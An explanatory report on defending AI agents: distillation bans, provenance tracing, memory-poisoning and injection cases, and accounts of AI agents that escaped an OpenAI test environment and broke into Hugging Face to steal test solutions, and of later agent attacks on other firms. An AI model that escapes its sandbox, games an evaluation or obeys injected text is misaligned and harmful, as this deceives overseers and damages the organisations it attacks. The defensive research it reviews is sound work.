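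By November, OpenAI was banning whole networks of accounts, thousands or even tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that early evidence suggests new methods cut the amount of data attackers collect by around 90 to 99 percent. This measure is more useful than the number of bans, which doesn't show how much data attackers still obtained.

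OpenAI has also trained its models to resist attempts to extract their reasoning. In its internal tests, such attempts succeeded on average 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report. This defence doesn't require the provider to know who is asking, but it protects only the reasoning, so an attacker can still collect final answers. Those answers appear to be less useful for training a model than the full reasoning. 新智元 reports that in an OpenAI experiment, a model trained on full reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests than one trained on summaries and answers.

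### Identity checks, account costs and shared warnings

Stronger identity checks supply the independent evidence that Sun and colleagues' proof leaves out. If a provider knows that one person owns five accounts, it can combine their histories and apply Magnet to the result. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, because attackers most often used these routes to set up fraudulent accounts.

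An identity check is less useful when an account has been stolen, because it confirms the identity of the owner rather than the thief sending the requests. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for AI model credentials, and the theft of these credentials has left victims with fraudulent cloud bills in the hundreds of thousands. A thief also takes over the account's history and looks like an established customer, which avoids any rule that is strict only with new customers. Resellers cause a similar problem, since the provider may verify the reseller without learning anything about its customers.

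Making new accounts expensive hurts large campaigns more than small ones. Suppose an account costs $20. An attacker who needs 25,000 accounts would pay $500,000, but one who spreads the five parts of a phishing attack over five accounts would pay only $100. Retrying with a new account each time would add to this, but sixteen attempts at one part would still cost only $320. A higher price would deter more attackers, but also more students and people in poorer countries.

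Limits on devices and payment cards make it harder to run many accounts without raising the price of each one. 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), another Chinese technology report, describes limits that OpenAI introduced around 2 November on how many paid accounts can use one device or card. A few days later, many users complained that they had lost their accounts. They included students, people who shared accounts, and some who insisted they had done nothing wrong. The report's explanations for the bans are speculation, and OpenAI had not commented when the report appeared. In an earlier case, a security researcher lost an account for supposed "Cyber Abuse" and got it back, with an apology, after 11 days.

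A customer banned because of a linking error may lose months of work along with the account, and when a provider bans a whole network, one mistaken link can affect many people at once. The provider could respond to a weak link by slowing the accounts down or asking for verification, and ban only groups of accounts that several signals connect. It should also have a person review appeals, since the customer may be the only one who can explain why two accounts share a payment card.

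Another approach is authorisation, where the provider checks whether a customer has permission for a particular use. For example, it could require proof of a contract before its model tests a company's network for weaknesses. This works for capabilities that few people need. It would not stop an attack split into ordinary-looking tasks, such as making a login page, because nobody should have to apply for permission to do those. Permission schemes also attract attackers, as Anthropic found with its security research programme. Each permission should therefore cover one job and expire when the job is done, so that a stolen account doesn't give an attacker unlimited access.

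Sharing information between providers helps when an attacker divides the work among them. In a joint advisory, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) report that extraction campaigns by Chinese companies are deliberately spread over several providers, cloud services and resellers, and switch automatically when one route closes. The agencies advise companies to compare activity across all of these and to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and subscriptions with unusually heavy use.

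OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already cooperate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Anthropic says partners who had seen the same attackers helped confirm some of its attributions. OpenAI shared information with the forum about the flaw behind the July campaign, and says other companies' models have the same flaw. Warnings about flaws are the easiest kind of information to share because they reveal nothing about customers.

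Detecting a task split across providers would require much more. If one company's model writes the login page and another's writes the email, the companies would have to exchange records of what their customers obtained, with an identifier for each customer. Most of those customers are honest, and many would object to a competitor receiving their records. The companies could share only the records of accounts that already look suspicious, but if the task is split well, neither account may look suspicious enough.

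The three agencies also suggest subtly altering answers to suspected extraction requests so that the answers are less useful for training. Unlike blocking, this doesn't immediately reveal to the attacker that the provider has noticed. But an honest customer suspected by mistake would receive worse answers without knowing it, and could not appeal. A provider therefore needs stronger evidence to use this method than to ask for verification.

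Even within one company, linking sessions requires keeping information about people who have done nothing wrong. Liao and colleagues list consent, retention and access to stored histories among the unsolved problems of their method. With Magnet, a provider could partly address this by keeping only the yes-or-no list for each account and deleting the conversations sooner. A list like the one in the phishing example reveals far less than six full conversations. But once the conversations were deleted, an analyst could not check whether the model had marked a capability correctly, and a customer accused of building a phishing kit could not point to the shop website that the login page was for.

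## Tracing what caused an agent's actions and file changes

When an agent sends a document to the wrong address, an investigator needs to find out where the address came from. A provenance graph records which inputs, processes and files led to which actions, so the investigator can work backward from the sent document.

Suppose an employee asks their office's AI assistant on Monday to look up a courier's collection times. An attacker has altered the courier's web page so that it also gives a false email address for paperwork, and the assistant saves that address in its memory file. On Thursday another employee asks the assistant to email the courier some customs forms. The assistant loads the memory file and sends the forms to the attacker.

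| Day | From | Event | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Courier's web page | Read | First session |
| Monday | Address on the page | Copied into an argument | Call to write a file |
| Monday | Call to write a file | Write | Memory file |
| Thursday | Memory file | Load | Second session |
| Thursday | Address in the memory file | Copied into an argument | Call to send a message |

Each row is one arrow in the graph. The investigator can follow the arrows backward from the email to the web page, then forward from the page to everything else it affected, including any other session that loaded the same file. A monitor that reads one session at a time has only Monday's rows or only Thursday's.

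### Graphs of ordinary computers

Security researchers developed these graphs to find intruders on ordinary computers. *Kairos* (Cheng, Lv and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual form. The nodes are processes (running programs), files and network connections, and the arrows are events from the operating system's log, such as a process reading a file or starting another process.

*SLEUTH* (Hossain, Milajerdi and colleagues, 2018) labels every node with how far the defender trusts it and how secret its data is. By default, a program's output gets the lowest trust label and the highest secrecy label among its inputs. *SLEUTH* raises an alarm when an event would serve a typical attacker's goal, such as sending out secrets, and data of unknown origin could have influenced the event. It then searches backward for the source and forward for the damage. In one case it reduced 38.5 million events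 to a graph of 130 events.

Detectors that discard old events can miss slow attacks. UNICORN (Han, Pasquier and colleagues, 2020) keeps a compact summary of a machine's whole history since startup. It gradually gives less weight to old events unless recent ones depend on them. Even if an intruder waits for weeks, the later steps of the attack still depend on the first, so the first step stays in the summary.

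KAIROS learns what normal activity looks like and scores each new event by how poorly it fits. Cheng and colleagues tested it on a simulated attack that began with a flaw in the Firefox browser and resumed a few days later inside a mail program. About 3,100 of 32.4 million log entries belonged to the attack. KAIROS produced a summary diagram with 29 arrows, which showed most of the attack but missed a few of the attacker's steps.

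Both UNICORN and KAIROS need a learning period with no attacker present, and all three systems need logs that the attacker can't alter.

### A language model in the middle of the graph

These graphs are less precise for an agent, because everything it reads goes into one stretch of text and the model may use one sentence and ignore the next. The operating system's log would record that the assistant connected to the courier's website and later wrote to its memory file, but not whether the saved address came from the website or from the employee.

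SLEUTH's default rule would treat the address as untrusted, which is correct here. But it would also treat everything else the assistant did after opening the page as untrusted, including work unrelated to the courier. If an assistant reads strangers' emails all day, the rule would soon mark all its output as untrusted. A useful graph for agents therefore has to connect individual values to their sources, as the second and last rows of the table do.

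### Agent-Sentry

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) traces an agent's actions to their sources using the model's own account. It adds fields to every tool in which the model must record where each argument came from and whether it copied, derived or made up the value. The software removes these fields before the tool runs. It also sorts the tools into those that act, those that read trusted data such as the user's contacts, and those that read material an outsider could have written.

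A classifier then compares each proposed action with recorded runs. It uses 17 measurements, such as which tools came before and what share of the arguments came from untrusted material, to estimate the probability that the action is malicious. Agent-Sentry allows the action if the probability is below 0.33 and blocks it at 0.66 or above. The classifier trains on recorded attacks as well as harmless runs, although Sequeira and colleagues describe the approach as learning the limits of legitimate behaviour. They also built a version that replaces the classifier with rules combining eleven simple tests.

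Unclear actions are checked against a list of recipients, account numbers and similar values from earlier harmless runs. If an action's values are on the list and come from a trusted source, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, a language-model judge compares the action with the user's request and short excerpts of the untrusted material.

In one example, the same email address is a legitimate recipient in some tasks and the recipient chosen by an attacker in others. Including it in a list of approved addresses would let the attack through, and leaving it out would block legitimate tasks. Agent-Sentry detects that the address came from a tool's result rather than from the user and passes the case to the judge, which finds that the user never asked to email anyone.

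Sequeira and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,299 harmless runs and 2,081 successful injections across seven agents. They also used the public tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a similar test environment.

| Test | Version | Harmless runs allowed | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own benchmark, on runs held back from training | Classifier | 96.4% | 96.8% |
| Own benchmark, on runs held back from training | Rules | 89.3% | 95.3% |
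| Public tasks, after training only on their own benchmark | Classifier | 64.4% | 90.9% |
| Public tasks, after training only on their own benchmark | Rules | 79.1% | 95.0% |
| Public tasks, on runs held back from training | Classifier | 69.1% | 91.2% |
| Public tasks, on runs held back from training | Rules | 87.1% | 93.2% |
| Public tasks, with the same runs for fitting and testing | Rules | 95.1% | 94.3% |

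The paper's abstract reports the figures in the last row, which are the least useful to a deployer because the rules had already been fitted to the test runs. The drop to 64.4 percent is more informative because it means a company whose employees phrase requests differently from the training data could lose more than a third of its legitimate runs. Many of the public tasks are requests like "pay the bill in this file", where the account number has to come from untrusted material, just as it would in an attack.

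The judge alone did about as well on the paper's own benchmark, allowing 98.0 percent of harmless runs and blocking 95.4 percent of attacks. With untuned instructions, the same model allowed only 82.0 percent of harmless runs and blocked only 75.5 percent of attacks. The main gain from the graph may therefore be speed. The full system sent only 3.1 percent of decisions to the judge and added about 0.07 seconds to an average run, compared with 2.4 seconds when the judge checked every action.

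### When the model misreports its sources

The model that names the sources is the one an attacker is trying to mislead. If it attributes an attacker's account number to the user, Agent-Sentry can often catch the mistake by searching the untrusted material for the same number. It also checks that a supposedly trusted source contains the value, and it treats sources it can't identify as unknown. But a text search may find nothing if the model has reworded or converted the value. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that these checks reduce the system's dependence on the model's account but don't remove it. In tests with three wordings of the injected instructions, Agent-Sentry blocked 90.8 to 92.3 percent of attacks, depending on the wording, but none of the wordings was designed to make the model misreport its sources.

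In *AGATE*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe software that records text as it enters the agent and looks for copied fragments in outgoing calls. In their example, a maintenance document tells an agent to publish a "deployment check" value from a local file in a public internet record, but the value is actually a secret key. AGATE can connect the outgoing value to the file regardless of what the model says about it. However, rewriting the value got past the check in one of their tests. AGATE also refused at least one step in six of eleven harmless file-processing jobs, because such jobs also copy text from one place to another.

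*DriftGuard* (2026) proposes estimating how much each retrieved memory contributed to a change in the agent's behaviour. This could in principle catch influence that leaves no copied text.

Even a perfect account of an action's sources doesn't establish that the user wanted the action. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026) builds a second graph of what the user's request permits, using a model that never reads the outside material, and compares it with what the agent does. If the user asks for a booking, a visit to an unrelated website stands out. The method doesn't cover attacks that corrupt a source the user asked the agent to consult, such as a courier's web page. Agent-Sentry has a similar weakness. If a user asks it to pay the bill in a file and the file is a convincing fake invoice, the model can report its sources accurately and still pay the attacker.

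### Attacks on an agent's self-state

The memory file in the courier example is part of the assistant's self-state, the memory, instructions and settings that it keeps and later acts on. In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026), mostly at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia, tested how well ordinary operating-system defences protect such files when agents run on the user's own machine.

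The study assumes that the attacker has no direct access to the machine but has already misled the agent through something it read. The agent then changes its own files, using permissions it needs for legitimate work. The operating system, the monitoring software and the backups run under a separate account that the agent can't alter. The study therefore measures what defenders can do after an injection has succeeded.

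A harmful change, like a well-split request, can look the same to a detector as an honest one. For example, saving the courier's real address and saving the attacker's could involve the same program, account and file, and nearly the same number of bytes.

The harmless runs came from four workloads: coding, research questions, operations work such as changing settings, and general office tasks. The researchers used 176 runs to teach the detectors normal behaviour and kept 60 for testing, made up of 20 tasks run three times each. The agent changed its self-state in 32 of the 60 test runs.

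The researchers also had 55 attack runs. In 35, malicious text led a model to make a lasting change to its own files. In the other 20, the researchers made the change themselves under the agent's account, for example by deleting a file or making it unreadable. Those 20 runs test the defences but don't show that text alone could have made a model do the same.

| Detector | What it looks for | Attacks flagged | Natural runs flagged | Of those, runs that changed self-state |
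|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Any difference in the files before and after | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 | 32 |
| Falco | Changes to listed files, as they happen | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 | 21 |
| STIDE | Unfamiliar sequences of system calls | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 | 32 |
| UNICORN | Unusual provenance graphs | 35 of 41 | 35 of 47 | 27 |
| Size and timing, one baseline | Writes of unusual size or timing | 19 of 23 | 10 of 60 | 10 |
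| Size and timing, baseline per workload | The same, compared with similar work | 20 of 23 | 7 of 60 | 7 |
| Logistic regression | A learned combination of write features | 15 of 23 | 7 of 60 | 7 |
| Decision tree | Learned yes-or-no tests on write features | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 | 3 |
| FIGS | A sum of small decision trees | 13 of 23 | 3 of 60 | 3 |

AIDE flagged every natural run that changed self-state and none of the others. It was set to report any change, so its 32 false alarms mainly show how often agents edit their own files in harmless runs, which depends heavily on the type of work. In the full set of harmless runs, operations sessions changed an average of 2.09 self-state items and coding sessions 0.15. No coding session changed more than one item, so an alert on every change would have flagged about 15 percent of them. A company that uses its agent only for coding might find this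 tolerable, especially if a developer can confirm each change.

STIDE caught every attack but also flagged 58 of the 60 natural runs, so its alarm barely distinguishes attacks from natural runs. UNICORN, designed to find intruders on ordinary machines, flagged 85 percent of the attacks it could analyse and 74 percent of the natural runs.

The five selective methods raised fewer false alarms, but they work only on file writes with a measurable size, so they could apply to only 23 of the 55 attacks. The decision tree detected 15 attacks, which is 65 percent of those 23 but only 27 percent of all 55. Its false-positive rate of 5 percent is uncertain because the 60 natural runs include only 20 different tasks. The researchers put the plausible range at 0 to 13 percent.

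Poor records don't explain these results. Chen and colleagues combined five sources of system data, and their checks found no lost events. They compared 21 attacks with 21 clean runs of the same tasks, and in all 42 runs the data showed which file had changed and that the agent had written to it. In 13 of the attacks, the malicious text had arrived in a file, and the data linked that file to the later write in 12 of them. The data showed the same kind of link in all 13 matching clean runs. The other eight attacks had no source file to link, because the text came from a user's message or over the network.

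Blocking changes was no better at separating approved changes from unapproved ones. Making the memory file read-only stopped direct edits, but the agent could still delete or replace the file. Three stronger controls stopped all six kinds of change in the test, but also blocked an update the operator had approved.

The researchers conclude that the operating system recorded the changes well, but without the context needed to judge them. Their evidence supports this for detectors that read only file and system activity. They did not test detectors that read the new text in a memory file, which might detect an order to forward every invoice. They suggest making each self-state update a separate decision, for instance by having the agent submit it to a trusted program. That program would still need information about where the courier's address came from, so it would probably work best with a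 record of sources like Agent-Sentry's or AGATE's.

### Delayed attacks through memory

An agent can save a poisoned memory long before using it. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) separates the attack into three steps: a document gets the assistant to save a false fact about the user, the assistant retrieves that fact in a later conversation, and the assistant acts on it. The document is no longer in the conversation when the assistant acts.

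In the first step, GPT-5.5 saved the false memory in up to 99.8 percent of tests, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 15 of 200 false memories meant to change an agent's actions. When the researchers combined all three steps, using a separate program to manage the memory, the attack changed the assistant's conversation in 41.0 to 73.9 percent of tests, depending on the model. It changed the assistant's actions with tools in up to 66 percent of tests when the later task was closely related to the attacker's goal.

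The attack's entry and the harm it causes then appear in different logs. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) tests an attack over four sessions. The agent saves the attacker's instruction in the first, does harmless work in the next two, and emails a sensitive document to the attacker in the fourth. The software clears the conversation between sessions, so the fourth session's log contains the email but not the outside text that led to it. Some products use a separate program to save memories after the conversation, so the first session's log may not show the instruction being saved.

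An investigator can join the two logs if they record both memory writes and memory reads. In a test by Li and colleagues, an attacker disguised a command to delete the agent's working folder as a maintenance rule, and the agent saved it as a preference. When the agent deleted the folder in a later session, their graph linked the deletion to the memory entry, and the entry to the original message. This match was easier because the agent had saved the command word for word instead of summarising it.

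Many systems add memories to the model's input automatically, without a tool call. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, found that a log of tool calls can show where the stolen data or the attacker's address came from only if the agent retrieves memories through a tool. When the agent had to do so, the log showed a memory read before the harmful action in all 289 successful attacks in the main comparison. When the software supplied the memory automatically, the log did not contain that read. A deployer can fill this gap by having the software log its own memory reads.

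The trace is useful for investigation but makes a poor alarm, because agents in harmless runs also look up an address before sending an email. An alert on that pattern flagged 24.7 to 57.6 percent of harmless runs across 13 models. If one run in a hundred were an attack, fewer than 4 percent of the alarms would be real. Leong earlier recommended the pattern as a first filter but has withdrawn that advice. Adding a check for outside recipients didn't solve the problem, because it flagged all 129 legitimate emails to other businesses.

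These delays also affect how long a deployer should keep its records. If the office deletes logs after 30 days, and the assistant saves the false address on 1 March and uses it on 20 April, the investigator will find the memory entry but not the page it came from. A fixed retention period can't solve this, because a memory can last for any length of time. AGATE's records of sources from earlier sessions also expire when storage runs short, so a patient attacker might be able to wait until they are gone.

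A better rule is to keep a record of each memory's origin for as long as the memory exists, and for some time after its deletion. The software can store the source, session and time with the entry. This takes little space and doesn't require keeping every conversation. If the assistant merges several entries into a summary, the summary should keep all their sources.

### Choosing which copy to restore

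Backups can undo a change that no detector stopped. Chen and colleagues found that backups under a separate account survived when the compromised agent tried to destroy them, while backups under the agent's own account did not. In another test, of eight attacks, the protected copies restored the damaged files exactly. However, the researchers already knew which copy was clean, and they did not solve the problem of how to choose one.

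Suppose the office copies the assistant's memory every night. The false address enters on Monday and the theft happens on Thursday. The copies from Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday all contain the false address. Sunday's copy doesn't, but restoring it erases everything the assistant has legitimately learned since. If the provenance graph shows when the address entered the file, the office can choose Sunday's copy with some confidence. Otherwise it has to guess how far back to go, and an older copy is safer but loses more work. Sunday's copy could also contain another poisoned entry that nobody has found.

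Removing only the bad entries would save more work. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed standard format for agents' memory operations, comes with a test that plants 30 false entries in a memory store and scores each attempt to repair it:

score = H(share of bad entries removed, share of useful memory kept) × resistance to the bad entries returning

H is the harmonic mean of the two shares, which is low if either is low, so doing nothing and wiping the whole memory both score zero. Software that searches the text for signs of attack scored 0.036, because a plausible false fact doesn't look like an injection. Repairs that used the recorded source of each entry did best. The same developers designed both the format and the test, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence. *MemSecBench* (2026) has a stricter standard for preservation and fails a repair if even one harmless memory that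 should have survived is missing.

Restoring an agent's full working state, not just its memory files, can cause new harm. In *ACRFence* (2026), researchers restored an agent to a point just before an action it had completed. The agent repeated the action in all ten trials, but in none of ten trials without a restore. A restored agent could pay the same invoice twice or reuse a single-use approval, because its restored state has no record of having done so. An attacker could cause this deliberately by crashing the agent after a payment. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found that only 27 of 435 works on long-running agents offered any way to roll back. It recommends recording irreversible actions so that the software can reuse the recorded result. The office would therefore need to keep its list of payments, sent messages and used approvals outside the state it restores, and have the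 software check that list before the agent acts again.

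## How real intrusions were noticed and contained

When AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's security tools produced alerts, but the agents kept working through the weekend. The record is unusually detailed. Hugging Face published a disclosure on 16 July and a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), eleven days later.

The agents were running on OpenAI's models. OpenAI says in its technical report that it was measuring the models' hacking abilities when the agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. About 700 agents took part, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). Hugging Face believes the agents inferred that it might store the solutions to the test and broke in to steal them, according to its summary, reprinted in Schneier's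 *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face's blue team knew none of this during the attack.

### From an uploaded dataset to the internal network

The agents first took over a code-testing machine that a stranger had left open on the internet, and used it as their base. This machine had no direct connection to Hugging Face's internal systems, but Hugging Face automatically processes datasets that people upload, so the agents uploaded datasets with malicious settings. Some made a processing machine return its own files, including passwords and keys, and others made it run the agents' code.

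Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* describes an earlier failed attempt. The agents tried to make the machine contact an internal address where cloud computers collect their credentials, but a filter on web addresses blocked the request. The filter didn't cover files on the machine, so it had no effect on the next attempt. A legitimate dataset would rarely need that internal address, so an alert on the blocked request could have been a good early warning.

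noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks the recorded actions down by day. A cluster, in the table, is a group of machines that the company manages together.

| Day (UTC) | Recorded actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's test environment and setting up a command channel |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance at low volume |
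| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Taking control of clusters and joining the internal network |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials and reaching the source code |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Taking data out, trying to stay in, cleaning up |

By 19:53 on Saturday the agents had full control of one machine, and at 21:23 they connected it to the company's private network. At 22:43 a single stolen credential gave them administrator rights over several clusters, because someone had mistakenly given a shared account far too much access. According to Hatagale, the agents took about thirteen hours to go from running code on one processing machine to controlling several clusters, so the code must have first run on Saturday morning.

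### An alert that paged nobody

Hugging Face already used a language model to separate likely attacks from everyday noise in its security alerts. This system gave the first signal when it connected several alerts into evidence of a break-in.

Neither the disclosure nor the summaries by noze and Hatagale give a time for that first signal. The disclosure was published on a Thursday and dates the detection to earlier that week, so the blue team probably recognised the attack on Monday, about two days after the agents got in. According to noze, the last recorded action was at 14:14 on Monday, after the team had cut network access. By then, the agents had gained control of the clusters more than 39 hours earlier.

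The two summaries disagree about what went wrong. In noze's account, several tools produced signals but nothing connected them during the attack. Hatagale writes that the system did connect them, but did not raise the alert's severity or page the staff on call. The company needed a better detector in the first case and a better paging rule in the second. The disclosure fits Hatagale's version better, since Hugging Face credits the connected signals with revealing the attack and then changed how it pages staff.

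Both accounts agree that the alert's severity stayed too low, and this was probably the largest missed chance. If someone had responded when the agents' code first ran on Saturday, the team would have had up to thirteen hours before the agents controlled several clusters.

An alert could easily look minor. Most of the recorded actions failed, as Fortune reports, and only 56, or 0.3 percent of the total, took data out. An analyst who read 100 actions at random would have had about a 27 percent chance of seeing any of those 56. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company's description of a successful path "hidden inside the noise" of thousands of failed ones.

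Failed attempts can also be useful evidence. The agents sent the cloud service many destructive commands in a test mode that only checks whether a command would work. A legitimate program might do this occasionally, but a machine that processes datasets has no obvious reason to test whether it can delete the company's infrastructure. A rule that counted such requests could have detected the attack without identifying the path that succeeded.

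### What the company contained

Hugging Face closed the two routes through its dataset processing, removed the agents from its clusters and rebuilt the machines they had controlled. It replaced the credentials the agents had touched and then began replacing others as a precaution. It also blocked its processing jobs from reaching the internal address that issues cloud credentials.

The agents did less damage than their access would have allowed. They opened five datasets that seemed to contain test solutions and read some records of searches. They also had permission to change source code, but the company found no unauthorised changes. An intruder seeking customers' data or planning to spread malware would have had the same access for 39 hours.

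According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July about stolen credentials it had found in its own investigation, but Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI realised only then that the two companies were investigating the same incident, which had ended a week earlier.

### The attack on Perplexity

In late October 2026, another AI agent began probing Perplexity, a company that runs an AI search service and an agent platform. The agent was looking for credentials for Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that sells access to several companies' models. Like the agent at Hugging Face, it tried to reach the internal address that issues cloud credentials, but here every attempt failed.

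The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reports that some of the attacker's web addresses pointed to a harmless machine when Perplexity's software first checked them, then switched to an internal one. The switch didn't work because the software checked the destination again when it connected. Separate permission checks stopped the agent from reaching other customers' data.

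The attacker created the first accounts between 24 and 28 October and used them sparingly. On 2 November the attacking agent sped up, sending about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. Perplexity's own agent product found the probing in the application logs that day and reported it to the security team. This first signal came five to nine days after the first accounts were created.

The missed chance to detect the attack came during the quiet days in October, but detection would have been hard because no single account showed the whole attack. When one account reached its request limit, the agent signed up for another, using more than 40 accounts and about 290 proxy addresses in total. A monitor would have had to link the new accounts by the content of their requests, which can wrongly group unrelated users together.

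The fast phase was much easier to see. Markovic (2026), in *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies*, reports that the cloud logs contained 3,681 failed attempts in 14 hours to open files, using more than 3,300 guessed names. A customer mistypes a file name once or twice. An attacker could avoid this alarm by guessing slowly, but the search would take much longer.

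Perplexity's team traced the server behind the attack while it was still going on. The attacker had left more than 10,000 publicly readable files there, which showed attacks on two other companies, and Perplexity notified both. At one of them, the agent had found a customer's access token in the history of a code repository. The token was no longer in the current code, but it still worked, and the agent used it to take administrative control of that customer's workspace.

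The loss was avoidable, because deleting a token from a file does not cancel it. The theft was also much harder to detect than the probing of Perplexity, because the agent had a working token and didn't need to guess. Perplexity hasn't named the two companies, so outsiders can't check whether either had noticed the theft before the warning. The agent obtained credentials there but never got the access to Bedrock models it was looking for, according to ThreatRoundup's *One Prompt, 276 Tasks* (2026).

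The attacker's files also suggest that after a failed or blocked probe, a blue team should keep watching the same system and look for the same accounts and addresses elsewhere. The agent recorded its findings as facts in a graph and created new tasks from them, including 276 from a single worker in one 19.5-hour campaign. It marked 37 lines of attack as dead ends and later returned to 19 of them to try something new.

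### An attack that takes fourteen minutes

In November 2026, David Kennedy, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, described on CNN a much faster attack. Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA, stole data* summarises his account. More than 30 types of AI agents probed an unnamed company, logged in with valid credentials and exploited a flaw in its second login check. They copied a large amount of data and then encrypted the entire file system, all within 14 minutes.

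The company noticed the attack only through the damage, about four and a half hours later, when its systems were failing and restarting and staff saw an outage. There were probably earlier signs, since copying so much data and rewriting every file are both unusual, but Kennedy doesn't say whether the company recorded them. International Business Times UK's *'Living on Borrowed Time'* (2026) calls the incident unverified. Without the company's name or logs, outsiders can't confirm the 14 minutes or find out what it would have taken to detect the attack earlier.

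Even if the times are wrong, the example is useful for planning. Suppose an alarm goes off in the second minute of a 14-minute attack. If the person on call takes five minutes to reach a computer and ten to understand the alarm, the attack will be over by the time they understand it. A faster detector wouldn't help much unless part of the response happened without that person.

*AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes agents that reportedly got into the company's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. That figure measures the agents' speed, so judging the detection would also require knowing when Anthropic's staff first noticed them, who ran them, and whether the company had authorised them. In an authorised test, staff may deliberately let the agents continue, so the figure alone doesn't establish that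 the company missed anything. Entry through third-party software creates a practical problem for any blue team, because the supplier may hold the earliest records of the attack.

Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry computer worm in 2017, thinks the talk of "machine speed" is mostly marketing. In *Machine Speed is a lie* (Hutchins, 2026), he points out that programs have spread between computers without human help since at least 1988. He recommends preventing attacks over reacting to them, and argues that none of the defences he recommends requires AI.

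The cases strongly support his argument. Address and permission checks protected Perplexity regardless of how many requests the agent sent. At Hugging Face, the agents relied on ordinary weaknesses, such as one account with rights over several clusters. But older worms mostly repeated a fixed set of tricks, while the agents at Hugging Face kept replacing failed attempts with new ones, so prevention has to hold against many different attempts in the same weekend. A company that has left one weakness open still needs a person or an automated system to respond.

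### The response, step by step

Suppose the office with the email assistant discovers on Thursday afternoon that the assistant has sent customs forms to the attacker's address. The blue team has six tasks. Some overlap, and a large team would do several at once.

To stop the run, the team should pause the session rather than close it, because the open session still contains the text that the assistant read. The team also has to stop any other agents the assistant started and any jobs it scheduled. At Hugging Face, the intruders had set up self-restarting programs on eleven machines, so deleting the programs one at a time would not have removed them.

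**Revoking credentials.** Pausing the assistant doesn't disable keys the attacker has already copied, so the team cancels every key the session could read, including those it has no record of the agent using. One of the secret stores that the Hugging Face intruders opened contained 136 keys. They also stole a signing key that let them issue new access tokens at will, so the company had to replace that key as well as cancel the stolen tokens.

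**Cutting network access** is meant to stop data from leaving and new commands from arriving. At Hugging Face, blocking one suspicious address was not enough, because the agents received commands through more than 100 single-use addresses on a public service, as well as through text-sharing sites and datasets on Hugging Face itself. They could switch between these channels, and many of the sites have good reputations. It is safer to block everything except a short list of destinations the affected system needs.

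**Copying logs** is listed fourth here, but it should begin at the first alarm because an intruder may delete records. The Hugging Face agents spent part of their last day cleaning up. The copies should include the model's full input, the tool calls and the current memory, and go to an account the agent can't use.

If the false courier address stays in the assistant's memory, the assistant may repeat the mistake in its next session. The team first stops it from loading the suspect entries, then decides what to remove or which backup to restore.

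To find other affected sessions, the team looks for every session that read the same web page, loaded the same memory entry, used the same key or contacted the same address. It also warns others, as Hugging Face did when it advised its users to replace their access tokens and check their recent activity.

The disclosure lists Hugging Face's measures without times, so it doesn't show whether the team followed this order. The order also has exceptions. If an attacker is copying a database, for example, cutting the network comes first.

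The table separates the parts of each step that software could do alone from those that need a person. This division is a judgement based on what each step interrupts and how easily someone can undo it.

| Step | Software can do alone | A person should decide | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the run | Pause one session | Stop all agents | One employee waits, or a whole office does |
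| Revoke credentials | Cancel a key made for that session | Replace keys that other services share | Services that depend on a shared key stop working |
| Cut network access | Block one agent's outgoing traffic | Disconnect a cluster or an office | Customers may lose the service |
| Preserve logs | Copy everything | Decide how long to keep it | Storage, and more private data at risk |
| Clean memory | Stop loading recent entries | Delete entries or restore a backup | The assistant forgets something useful |
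| Search other sessions | Run the search | Decide which matches are part of the attack | Analysts' time |

### What a false alarm should be allowed to cost

An automatic step makes sense when the harm it is likely to prevent exceeds the disruption it is likely to cause. If p is the probability that an alarm is real, L is the loss that the step would prevent, and C is the cost of taking the step by mistake, a defender should act when

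p > C ÷ (C + L)

Suppose a leak of the payroll file would cost the office $50,000. Pausing one session by mistake costs perhaps $10 of an employee's time, so a pause is worthwhile if more than about one alarm in 5,000 is real. Replacing a shared key might interrupt $2,000 worth of work, so it is worthwhile if more than about one alarm in 26 is real. Disconnecting the whole office for an afternoon would cost $20,000, so more than about two alarms in seven would have to be real.

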